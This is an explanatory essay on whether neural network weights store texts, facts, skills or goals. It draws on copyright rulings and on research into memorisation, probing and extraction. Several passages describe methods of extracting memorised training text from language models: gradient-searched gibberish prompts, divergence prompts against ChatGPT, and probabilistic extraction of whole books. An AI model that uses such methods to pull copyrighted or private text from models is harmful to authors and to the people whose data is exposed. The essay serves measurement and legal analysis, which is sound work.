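# In What Sense Do Neural Network Weights Contain Facts, Skills or Goals?

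## What weights are, and four tests of what they contain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically by adjusting them against examples. Chatbots and image generators are neural networks, and the people who regulate, sell or study them regularly have to say whether a trained network contains things like a song lyric, somebody's home address, a method for making a poison, or an aim that its developers never intended. Nobody could read any of these directly from the list of weights, so people have to define what it means for one of them to be "in" the model before they can check.

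In November 2025, the High Court of Justice in London held in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion stored no copy of the photographs in dispute. A week later, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that two of OpenAI's language models did contain the words of nine German songs. The evidence differed, since the models in the Munich case had reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple questions, while nobody in the London case had shown that any of the disputed photographs could be extracted. But both rulings depend on a view of what it takes for a list of numbers to store something, which is as much a matter of arithmetic as of law.

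### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to compute the number it passes on. A weight sets how strongly one input counts. Units usually also add a constant, called the bias, and engineers tend to call all these numbers together "weights" or "parameters". A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. After running these through its layers, it gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

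A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They are temporary and differ for every input, whereas the weights stay the same. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) makes this distinction within the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer's attention layers build up a short-term store of the current text, which the program discards after the run, while its feed-forward layers hold a long-term memory. The attention layers also have weights, which remain after the run. If a user pastes a phone number into a chat, the number is in the activations while the program is working on that chat. It is not in the weights unless somebody later trains the model on the conversation.

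Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, a formula measures how wrong its outputs are, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process is called gradient descent, and for a large model it is repeated a great many times. The High Court of Justice quotes a technical primer, accepted by both sides in the London case, which explains that one image has only a limited effect on the weights. Its effect competes with those of the other images in the same batch, and the weights move most consistently where many images would change them in the same direction. Duplicated images are presumed to be the main exception. A network can learn general patterns with most of its weights and still use some of them to memorise individual examples.

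Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LG München I describes the usual kind for chatbots, in which developers train the model on selected questions with ideal answers and then on human ratings of, for instance, how clear and polite its replies are. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas a prompt is an input that changes only the activations, so its effect is gone when the run ends.

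### A memory made of two numbers

A list of numbers can store something that does not appear in the list, and two weights are enough to show how. Suppose a memory has to return 5 for the input (0.6, 0.8) and 10 for the input (0.8, −0.6). Each input is a key and each output is its value, much as "Paris" might bring back "Eiffel Tower". The memory stores the pairs by multiplying each key by its value and adding the results, which gives the two weights. To look up a key, it multiplies the key's first number by the first weight and its second number by the second weight, then adds the two products.

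| Key | Value | Value times key | What the weights (11, −2) return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | 6.6 − 1.6 = 5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 10 | (8, −6) | 8.8 + 1.2 = 10 |

The third column adds up to (11, −2), and those two numbers are the whole memory. They give back both answers, 5 and 10, exactly, though neither answer is among the weights. Neither weight belongs to just one pair, because changing either one changes both answers. If the first weight drops from 11 to 10, the answers become 4.4 and 9.2. If the first stays at 11 and the second changes from −2 to 0, they become 6.6 and 8.8.

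This method works because the two keys are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying a key by itself in this way gives 1, and multiplying it by the other key gives 0, so each lookup returns its own value and none of the other. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kohonen in 1972. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) states the rule for any matrix, or grid of weights. Adding a new value times its key stores that value, provided that the new key is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

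Training arrives at the same weights as this sum. The weights start at (0, 0). Given the first key, the memory returns 0, which is 5 too low, so one full-sized step of gradient descent adds 5 times the key, giving (3, 4). Given the second key, the memory returns 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, which is 10 too low, so the next step adds 10 times that key, giving (11, −2). *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) proves a general result of this sort, in which gradient descent on pairs of inputs and outputs produces a weighted sum of the pairs.

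*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues about linear layers, which only multiply and add. After training by gradient descent, such a layer gives exactly the same outputs as a memory that stores every training input as a key and the error made on that input as its value. The paper concludes that these layers retain information about all their training inputs and never "forget".

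An item can affect the weights without being recoverable from them. Two weights have room for only two perpendicular keys. Adding a third pair anyway, say the value 7 under the key (1, 0), changes the weights to (18, −2). The three keys should now return 5, 10 and 7, but they return 9.2, 15.6 and 18. All three pairs affected the sum, but nobody can work back from two numbers to three values, even with all the keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes the same limit in a working design, where a fixed-size memory that keeps taking in new associations ends up returning blends of several values.

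Large networks can store far more. A matrix that takes keys of a thousand numbers has a thousand exactly perpendicular keys available and many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* cites a result that the number of pairs such a matrix can store under random keys grows in proportion to its number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor. But in transformers the keys overlap, as *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes, and recall mixes in values from other memories. This interference is weaker when the network selects more sharply among its keys. Real networks also put many matrices in sequence with other operations in between, so the two-number memory illustrates at best one small part of a real network, though researchers have observed layers of real transformers behaving like key-value memories.

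The example still shows that a model could be storing a work even if it contains no file of that work, contrary to a common argument. The experts in the London case agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that it can produce images nearly identical to some of them. Both statements can be true, just as a memory can return 5 without containing a 5.

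An argument from size is somewhat stronger. One of the datasets used to train Stable Diffusion takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, which is smaller by around five orders of magnitude. The weights therefore can't keep everything in the dataset, though they may still keep a few hundred particular pictures.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that every answer was stored. The two-number memory returns 11 for the key (1, 0), which nobody used in setting it up. It returns something for any key, so an answer alone does not show that anybody put it in.

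### Facts, skills, goals, and things that hide them

The word "contain" means different things for different kinds of content. A memorised text or photograph is the simplest kind, because it can be compared with an original. A fact, as the word is used here, is a claim that can be true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. False claims are included because a model can learn a mistake from its training data in the same way as a truth. A skill is a way of doing something, such as adding two numbers, translating from Polish or finding the bug in a program. We can ask how well and how reliably a person or model exercises a skill, but not whether the skill is true.

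A goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it changes its moves but still plays towards a win. Goals are distinct from facts and skills. A language model may contain many facts about what chess players try to do and still play badly itself, and a model skilled at writing persuasive letters could use that skill for a charity or for a fraud.

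A weights file does nothing until a computer runs it, so most claims about its contents are claims about what would happen if it were run. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, and it is present even when the condition is not. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. Similarly, the weights (11, −2) are disposed to return 5 for the key (0.6, 0.8), whether or not anyone ever presents that key.

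If we pack the glass in foam and drop it, it survives, but it is just as fragile as before and will break if we drop it again without the foam. The foam is a mask, something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Melting the glass down and casting it as a paperweight does remove the fragility.

The two-number memory allows both treatments. A line of code that blanks out the answer whenever it is 5 acts as a mask and leaves the weights at (11, −2). Subtracting (3, 4) from the weights removes the 5 itself. The weights become (8, −6), and the first key now returns 0 while the second still returns 10.

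Anyone can see which of these has happened when there are two numbers on the page, but not when there are billions of weights. Fine-tuning may also produce a mask that is itself part of the weights. A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost it or may have learned to withhold it, and the two can look the same on ordinary questions.

### The four tests

Researchers and courts have four main tests for whether a model contains an item. The tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another.

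An *extraction test* checks whether some query can make the model output a specific item in recognisable form. The lawyers in the Munich case ran one when they gave a chatbot a song's title, asked for the words, and compared the reply with the published lyrics.

In a *probing test*, the researcher checks whether a separate, usually small, decoder can recover the item from the network's internals (most often its activations) rather than its answers. The decoder may succeed even when the model's output never mentions the item.

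A *behavioural test* checks whether the model acts, across varied conditions, as a system with the fact, skill or goal would. Varying the conditions matters because one correct sum may be due to luck or memorisation. Somebody testing for arithmetic would use sums that are unlikely to be in the training data and present them in several forms.

In a *retraining test*, researchers train the network a little further, without supplying the item, and check whether it appears. Similarly, if someone who learned French at school takes a week of lessons and recalls words that the lessons never used, they must still have had those words in memory.

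Tests can give conflicting results, as with the packed glass. Dropping the glass in its foam is a behavioural test under one condition, and the glass seems sturdy. Unpacking it is closer to a retraining test, because it removes an obstacle without adding fragility. Similarly, a model with a masked skill would fail every ordinary request, then recover the skill after brief training on something else. Anyone who reports that a model "does not have" the skill needs to say which of the two results they mean.

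### The model and the system around it

Few people deal with weights directly. In a commercial chatbot, the model is one part of a larger system. The developer may place instructions before the user's prompt. A retrieval component may search the web or a database and add what it finds to the input. Filters may block certain prompts or answers. Any of these can add an item to the output that the weights do not contain, or withhold one that they do.

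The most obvious risk in an extraction test is that the chatbot looks up the lyrics online rather than producing them from its weights. The claimant's lawyers in Munich dealt with this by building custom agents (versions of the chatbot with their own settings) and switching off web search in them. LG München I records that no online search took place, and that the agents carried an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert on lyrics who could reproduce every song correctly and in full. That instruction was also part of the system, but it contained no lyrics, so the lyrics had to come from somewhere else.

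On one view, even the choice of the next token happens outside the model. The weights fix a set of probabilities for a given input, and a separate procedure then draws from them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the procedure always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less likely tokens more often. The claimant in Munich argued that the model always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and that the variety in a chatbot's replies comes afterwards, from the operator's design choices. On that account, a chatbot's contents have not changed when it gets a lyric right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

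In the London case, Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, blocked the prompts that had produced the allegedly infringing pictures, and Getty Images dropped that part of its claim. A filter that blocks prompts changes what a service returns but not the weights. This difference may hardly matter to people who use Stability's hosted service, DreamStudio, since they never receive the weights. But the High Court of Justice found that Stability had put the weights of several versions online, and that people in Britain had downloaded them perhaps millions of times. In its notice for version 2, Stability advised against using the weights in products "without additional safety mechanisms", but anyone who has downloaded them can choose whether to add such mechanisms.

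## Separating what is stored from what the test supplies

The system around a model can add things to its output, and so can the person running the test. Take the two-number memory again, with its weights (11, −2). If a tester presents the key (1066/11, 0), the memory returns 1066. This doesn't show that the weights contain the year 1066, because the tester put the year into the key and the weights only did the multiplication. The tester could get 1789 or any other number the same way.

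Any list of numbers can be decoded into any text if the reader already knows the text when choosing the decoding rule. A similar problem can affect all four tests. The query in an extraction test can contain the text it is meant to extract, and a probe can learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. The examples in a behavioural test may teach the behaviour, and retraining may install a skill rather than reveal it. So a positive result shows little about what the weights store until we know how much the test supplied.

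### Pi, a one-time pad, a ZIP file and a prompt

The digits of pi look random, and if they really behave that way, they contain every phone number and every novel converted to digits. But to find an eight-digit phone number, you need to know its position. It will typically first appear around the hundred-millionth digit, and writing down that position takes about eight digits, as many as the number itself. Sometimes the position takes fewer digits to write. Six nines in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place, so three digits are enough to locate a six-digit string. The chance of a given six-digit string appearing that early is less than one in a thousand, and each further digit saved is ten times less likely.

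A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the encrypted message is 4821. Subtracting the key 3865 digit by digit, and adding ten wherever a result is negative, gives 1066. Subtracting the key 3142 the same way gives 1789. Without the key, 4821 is equally consistent with every four-digit message, so it contains no information about which one the sender encrypted, even if the sender produced it from 1066.

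A ZIP file of a novel looks just as random, but the objection fails here. The people who wrote the unzipping program had never seen the novel, and the same program opens millions of other files, so the text it produces depends on the file it is given.

The last case is the most common in practice. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph will usually do so, whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. For this reason, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, argue against counting a training text as memorised if any prompt at all produces it, since every text would then qualify. It can also be hard to tell that a prompt is supplying the text. A search program can find gibberish prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models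 memorize?*, note that people can coerce language models into outputting almost any string.

The ZIP file differs from the other cases because the reader has to supply little of the answer. Researchers can control for what the reader supplies by giving a second model the same help, penalizing longer queries, or restricting the decoder.

### Bits over a reference model

We can express the probabilities that a language model gives to tokens as costs in bits. An outcome with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a coin toss costs one bit and a one-in-four chance costs two. The cost of a whole text is the sum over its tokens, and it is also roughly the length to which a compression program could shrink the text with the model's help. To find out how much a model has stored of an item *x*, given a query *q*, we compare its cost with that of a reference model, one trained in the same way but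 without *x*:

bits stored = log₂ p_model(x | q) − log₂ p_ref(x | q)

If a model assigns a probability of 98% to each correct token in a 50-token passage, its loss is 0.029 bits per token, or about 1.5 bits for the passage. A reference model that assigns each one 10%, a decent guess for ordinary prose, has a loss of 3.32 bits per token, or about 166 bits in all. The difference of roughly 165 bits is due to training on the passage. The first model would produce the passage word for word in about 36% of attempts, and the second in one attempt out of 10⁵⁰.

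When the prompt contains a paragraph and asks for it to be repeated, the measure is close to zero. The reference model can copy the paragraph too, so it takes almost no bits to encode under either model. The measure also limits how likely a large difference is to arise by chance. If the text had come from the reference model and played no part in training, the probability of a difference of *k* bits or more would be at most 2⁻ᵏ, for a query chosen in advance.

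Morris and colleagues define memorisation in much this way. They start from the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. Nobody can compute this length in general, so they estimate it from the models' probabilities. In their version, the second code length uses whichever model gives the text the higher probability, so the score never falls below zero. They first trained GPT-style models on random strings, where the reference probability is exact and there is nothing general to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

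With real text, the estimate of how much a model has stored depends on the reference model it is compared with. The paper's example is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that answers correctly seems to have stored about 103 bits if the reference model can only guess digits, and almost nothing if the reference model can multiply. Neither figure is wrong, but only the second separates memorising the answer from knowing how to work it out.

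In their text experiments, Morris and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as their reference model, trained on a much bigger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. This is a sensible way to measure what a small model has learned beyond general knowledge of language. It would be a poor choice in a copyright dispute, because the reference model may have memorised the same passage, and the subtraction would then remove the memorisation in dispute. Training models with and without the passage and comparing them is a cleaner method, but Schwarzschild and colleagues call it impractical for legal use because of the cost of retraining a large model. If the passage is widely quoted, every copy would also have to be found and removed.

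The measure can also show a very large difference in bits when the model never stored *x*. If a researcher searches for gibberish that makes one particular model produce *x*, the same gibberish will do nothing in the reference model. To prevent this, the researcher has to either fix the query before seeing the model's outputs or count the bits in the query against the difference.

### Queries shorter than the answer

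Schwarzschild and colleagues count the query. Their adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text *y* by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly *y*, with both lengths in tokens and the model always choosing its most probable next token:

ACR = |y| / |x*|, where x* is the shortest prompt that produces y

A ratio above 1 means that the output is longer than the prompt. Since nobody can try every prompt, the search program starts with five random tokens and uses the model's gradients to guide replacements until the prompt produces the exact text or the attempt times out. After a success, it tries again with one token fewer, and after a failure, with five more. The search can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

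They checked the method on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. It compressed none of 100 random token strings and no sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. The 1.4-billion-weight model compressed 47 of 100 famous quotations, but only 11 after ChatGPT paraphrased them. The paper concludes from this drop that the test detects exact wording rather than ideas. The 11 paraphrases count slightly against that conclusion, though some may have kept enough of the original words to draw on the stored quotation.

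The threshold ratio of 1 is also a convention, and arithmetic suggests that it is lenient. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 15.6 bits, whereas our ordinary passage took 3.32 bits per token to encode. Eleven well-chosen prompt tokens could therefore, in principle, carry all 166 bits of the 50-token passage, giving a ratio of about 4.5 with nothing stored. No ratio found for the news articles came close to this, and that result supports the test more than the token count does. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the threshold open, but suggest requiring the model to compress the text more than an ordinary program such as gzip does, or more than another language model known not to have trained on the text. When they compared the ratios with those of SMAZ, a compressor for short strings, far fewer texts counted as memorised.

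Schwarzschild and colleagues also mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which yields thousands of tokens from a handful. The model contributes nearly all of this output by using a skill. They leave such cases in a grey area because their concern is creative works. Comparison with a reference model would settle this case, since any competent chatbot can count without having memorised that particular list.

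### Limiting the decoder

In a probing test, the most likely source of information supplied by the test is the decoder, or probe. Researchers train it on labelled examples, and it may simply learn the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a network's activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

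Their remedy was to also train probes on a control task, with labels the model could not have learned. For the real task, they trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe could get these tags right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe, which only multiplies and adds, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its success on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer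 to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that this handicaps probes for no good reason. If the aim is to find out how much information is there, one should use the best probe available. They then showed that this aim makes little sense. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let *S* be a sentence, *T* some property of it such as the part of speech of its third word, and *f(S)* the activations that a network computes from it. Then

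I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. And if different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so nothing is lost either and the two sides are equal. The activations of BERT, the model they studied, therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for an untrained network with random weights, as long as it keeps different sentences apart.

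An unlimited probe therefore measures the language, and training can only have changed how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues found support for this when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In Turkish, their estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower than for fastText, although theory rules out a negative difference. BERT's representations contained the information, but the probe had too little training data to extract it. The paper ends by urging others to define "ease of extraction" properly.

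Facts raise the same problem, because anyone with a list of capitals can get from the name "France" to its capital. To show that the network has the list, a probe has to succeed on countries the probe was not trained on.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the reader into the definition. First choose a set *V* of permitted decoders. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average cost that any of them achieves in predicting *Y* with no help, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest they achieve when they can see *X*. The usable information is the difference:

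I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If *V* includes every possible decoder, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, under a known public key. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the message, so in the ordinary sense the encrypted text contains all of it. For a realistic reader, the usable information is about zero until somebody decrypts the text. With a one-time pad, the usable information is zero for every choice of *V*. A trained network can act like decryption for a simple probe, by turning information the probe couldn't use into a form it can.

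The answer now depends on *V*, and no theorem determines which *V* to use. Xu and colleagues call making this assumption explicit "a feature instead of a bug". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes the same approach to comparing networks, using *V* to limit how complicated a map from one to the other may be.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for the decoder instead of choosing a limit in advance. Imagine that two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the other the correct tags in as few bits as possible. She can send a decoder, described by its own weights θ, and then whatever is still needed to correct its guesses:

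description length = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation for word *i*, yᵢ its tag, and L(θ) the cost of sending the decoder. In a second version, the online code, she never sends a decoder. She sends a small batch of tags in full, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch, and so on. A probe that needs many examples is expensive because the early batches compress badly. The two versions gave similar results. These are the figures for the online code, on ELMo and the same kind of random tags that Hewitt and Liang used:

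| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Without any decoder, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the nonsense tags than on the real ones, but description length also reflects how hard that accuracy was to achieve. Accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up. It put the real and nonsense tags in the wrong order on layer 0 in eight of ten probe designs, while description length put them in the right order in all ten. In a separate comparison, replacing the trained weights above layer 0 with random ones lowered accuracy on layer 1 by only about two points, but lengthened the online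 code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Researchers still use control tasks, and what a result means depends on the control they choose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe has merely fitted the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's success on random tags is due to the probe alone, because if it were, the probe should do equally well on any activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies two controls to the same probes, which predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random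 label, to measure what the probe detects beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, to measure whether the probe can tell good activations from bad ones at the same point.

### Skills, algorithms and goals

A skill has no fixed text to compress, but it does have a score. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity C(T) of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ. The information that the weights contain about the task is then

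I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

They tried this on school maths problems. Unaided, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of them. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a paragraph of plain text, raised one model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A paragraph is too short to teach school maths from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from the weights. With random weights as a baseline, the best program got the smaller Olmo3-7B to only 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pre-training.

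Still, this is more a definition than a measurement. The length of the shortest program is uncomputable, so any known program gives only an upper limit on C(T | θ), and Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to estimate C(T). Changing the programming language changes every length by at most a constant, but the constant may be much larger than 4,358 bits. The researchers chose Python and did not count its libraries towards program length. If one of those libraries could solve school maths problems, C(T) would be very small and the weights would seem to contribute nothing.

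*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies similar accounting to the retraining test. A model with a latent skill and a model without it may start with the same score and both improve with training, so the paper measures how many bits of information about the task training adds to the weights.

Some researchers want to know which algorithm a network uses, not only whether it can do a task. The decoder objection applies fully to this question. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common method for matching networks to algorithms. The researcher trains a map from the network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They then take the part of the activations that supposedly holds one step, replace its value with the value from another input, and check whether the output changes as it should under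 the algorithm. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that it would work on new inputs. In experiments, though, Sutter and colleagues found maps that worked on held-out examples. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a complicated enough map, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. That is a reason to prefer simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple a map should be, because nobody knows in advance how networks encode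 information.

Goals are harder still, because a goal comes with neither a text nor a score. A reference model can partly help. If a model trained on certain data makes different choices from one trained without it, across many situations, the difference in bits measures how strongly the data changed the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is one goal or a hundred separate habits. The observer also has as much freedom as the reader of pi, since any record of behaviour fits the "goal" of doing exactly what the record shows. We can limit that freedom by counting the bits needed to describe the goal, as Voita and Titov do for a decoder. "It is trying to win" takes a few words and predicts a chess program's moves in positions that nobody has seen before, while a goal that lists the moves one by one is as long as the game and predicts nothing new. The rules of chess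 define "win", but there is no standard vocabulary for a language model's goals, and a goal that takes one word in one vocabulary may take a page in another.

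## Memorised text: what extraction shows

Before running an extraction test, researchers have to decide how much of the text they may supply and how long a match must be to count. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from these two choices.

### From yes or no to a probability

On the broadest definition, a training text is extractable if someone who does not have it can get the model to produce it. Carlini and colleagues published the first study of extraction from a large language model in 2021. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so early studies used the public internet as a stand-in. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) mentions that they checked outputs by hand with Google. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT with prompts unrelated to that text. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, that exactly matched data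 OpenAI had probably used for training. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Discoverable extraction starts instead from a known passage of training data. The tester splits the passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it continues with the second. Each part is usually 50 tokens long. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each passage gets one try and a yes-or-no result. A tester who has the data can check thousands of passages, including many that an outsider would never find. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* therefore treats the result as a loose upper limit on what an attacker could recover, and what outsiders actually recover as a loose lower limit.

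The upper limit can be too low, though. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia. After a 50-token opening, the model picked the right token 36 times in a row. The next correct token was its second choice, so the output diverged from the original and the test recorded a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the model sometimes takes that second choice, and every remaining token of the original is then its first choice. It produces the whole continuation in 16.2% of tries.

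Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no with this probability. Call it *p*. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the text appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example of a 50-token passage at 98% per token, *p* is about 36%. Small drops in the probability per token make a very large difference:

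| Probability per token | *p* for 50 tokens | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 6 |
| 91.2% | 1% | 230 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 quadrillion |

*p* can be calculated without making all these tries. One pass through the model with the whole passage as input gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives *p*, even when it is too small for the text ever to turn up in practice. Hayes and colleagues don't say how many tries are reasonable, because that depends on the text. Many tries may be reasonable for someone looking for a credit card number, for example, because they can check each candidate elsewhere and need only one to be right.

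Exact matching also misses text that differs from the original by a comma or a spelling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. It found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when allowing small differences. For some passages, the chance of a near copy was over 85% even though the chance of an exact copy was zero.

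### Telling memory from a good guess

A capable model correctly completes many sentences it has never seen. A reference model is one way to allow for this. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) instead run the same test on the same model, using comparable passages it cannot have seen. They count a training passage as memorised only if it scores higher than those passages.

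The test on OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages but also 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent extraction rate could be reached without having seen the text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% overstated the false-positive rate, because it came from a single later passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

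The comparison also weakens the compression test of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which had detected no memorisation in news articles published after a model's training. Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Meta's Llama 2 13B and found a short prompt that produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The short prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

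### Books in models that anyone can download

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models' developers had used for training. For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, used the first half as the opening and computed *p* for the second half. They counted a continuation as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, then measured how much of the book the extracted continuations covered.

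Llama 3.1 70B, the 70-billion-weight version, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 50% |
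|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Meta trained both Llama models on Books3, and Pythia's training data included it too, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor predictor of how much of it a model will memorise. Memorisation also varies widely between models of similar size from different companies. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in any model. Heavily memorised books were often popular, and passages from popular books also appear in many places elsewhere online.

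To check for false positives, the researchers ran the test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The test found matches in only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025. In one of these, a novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a *p* of 10⁻¹⁵, even with openings of up to 800 tokens.

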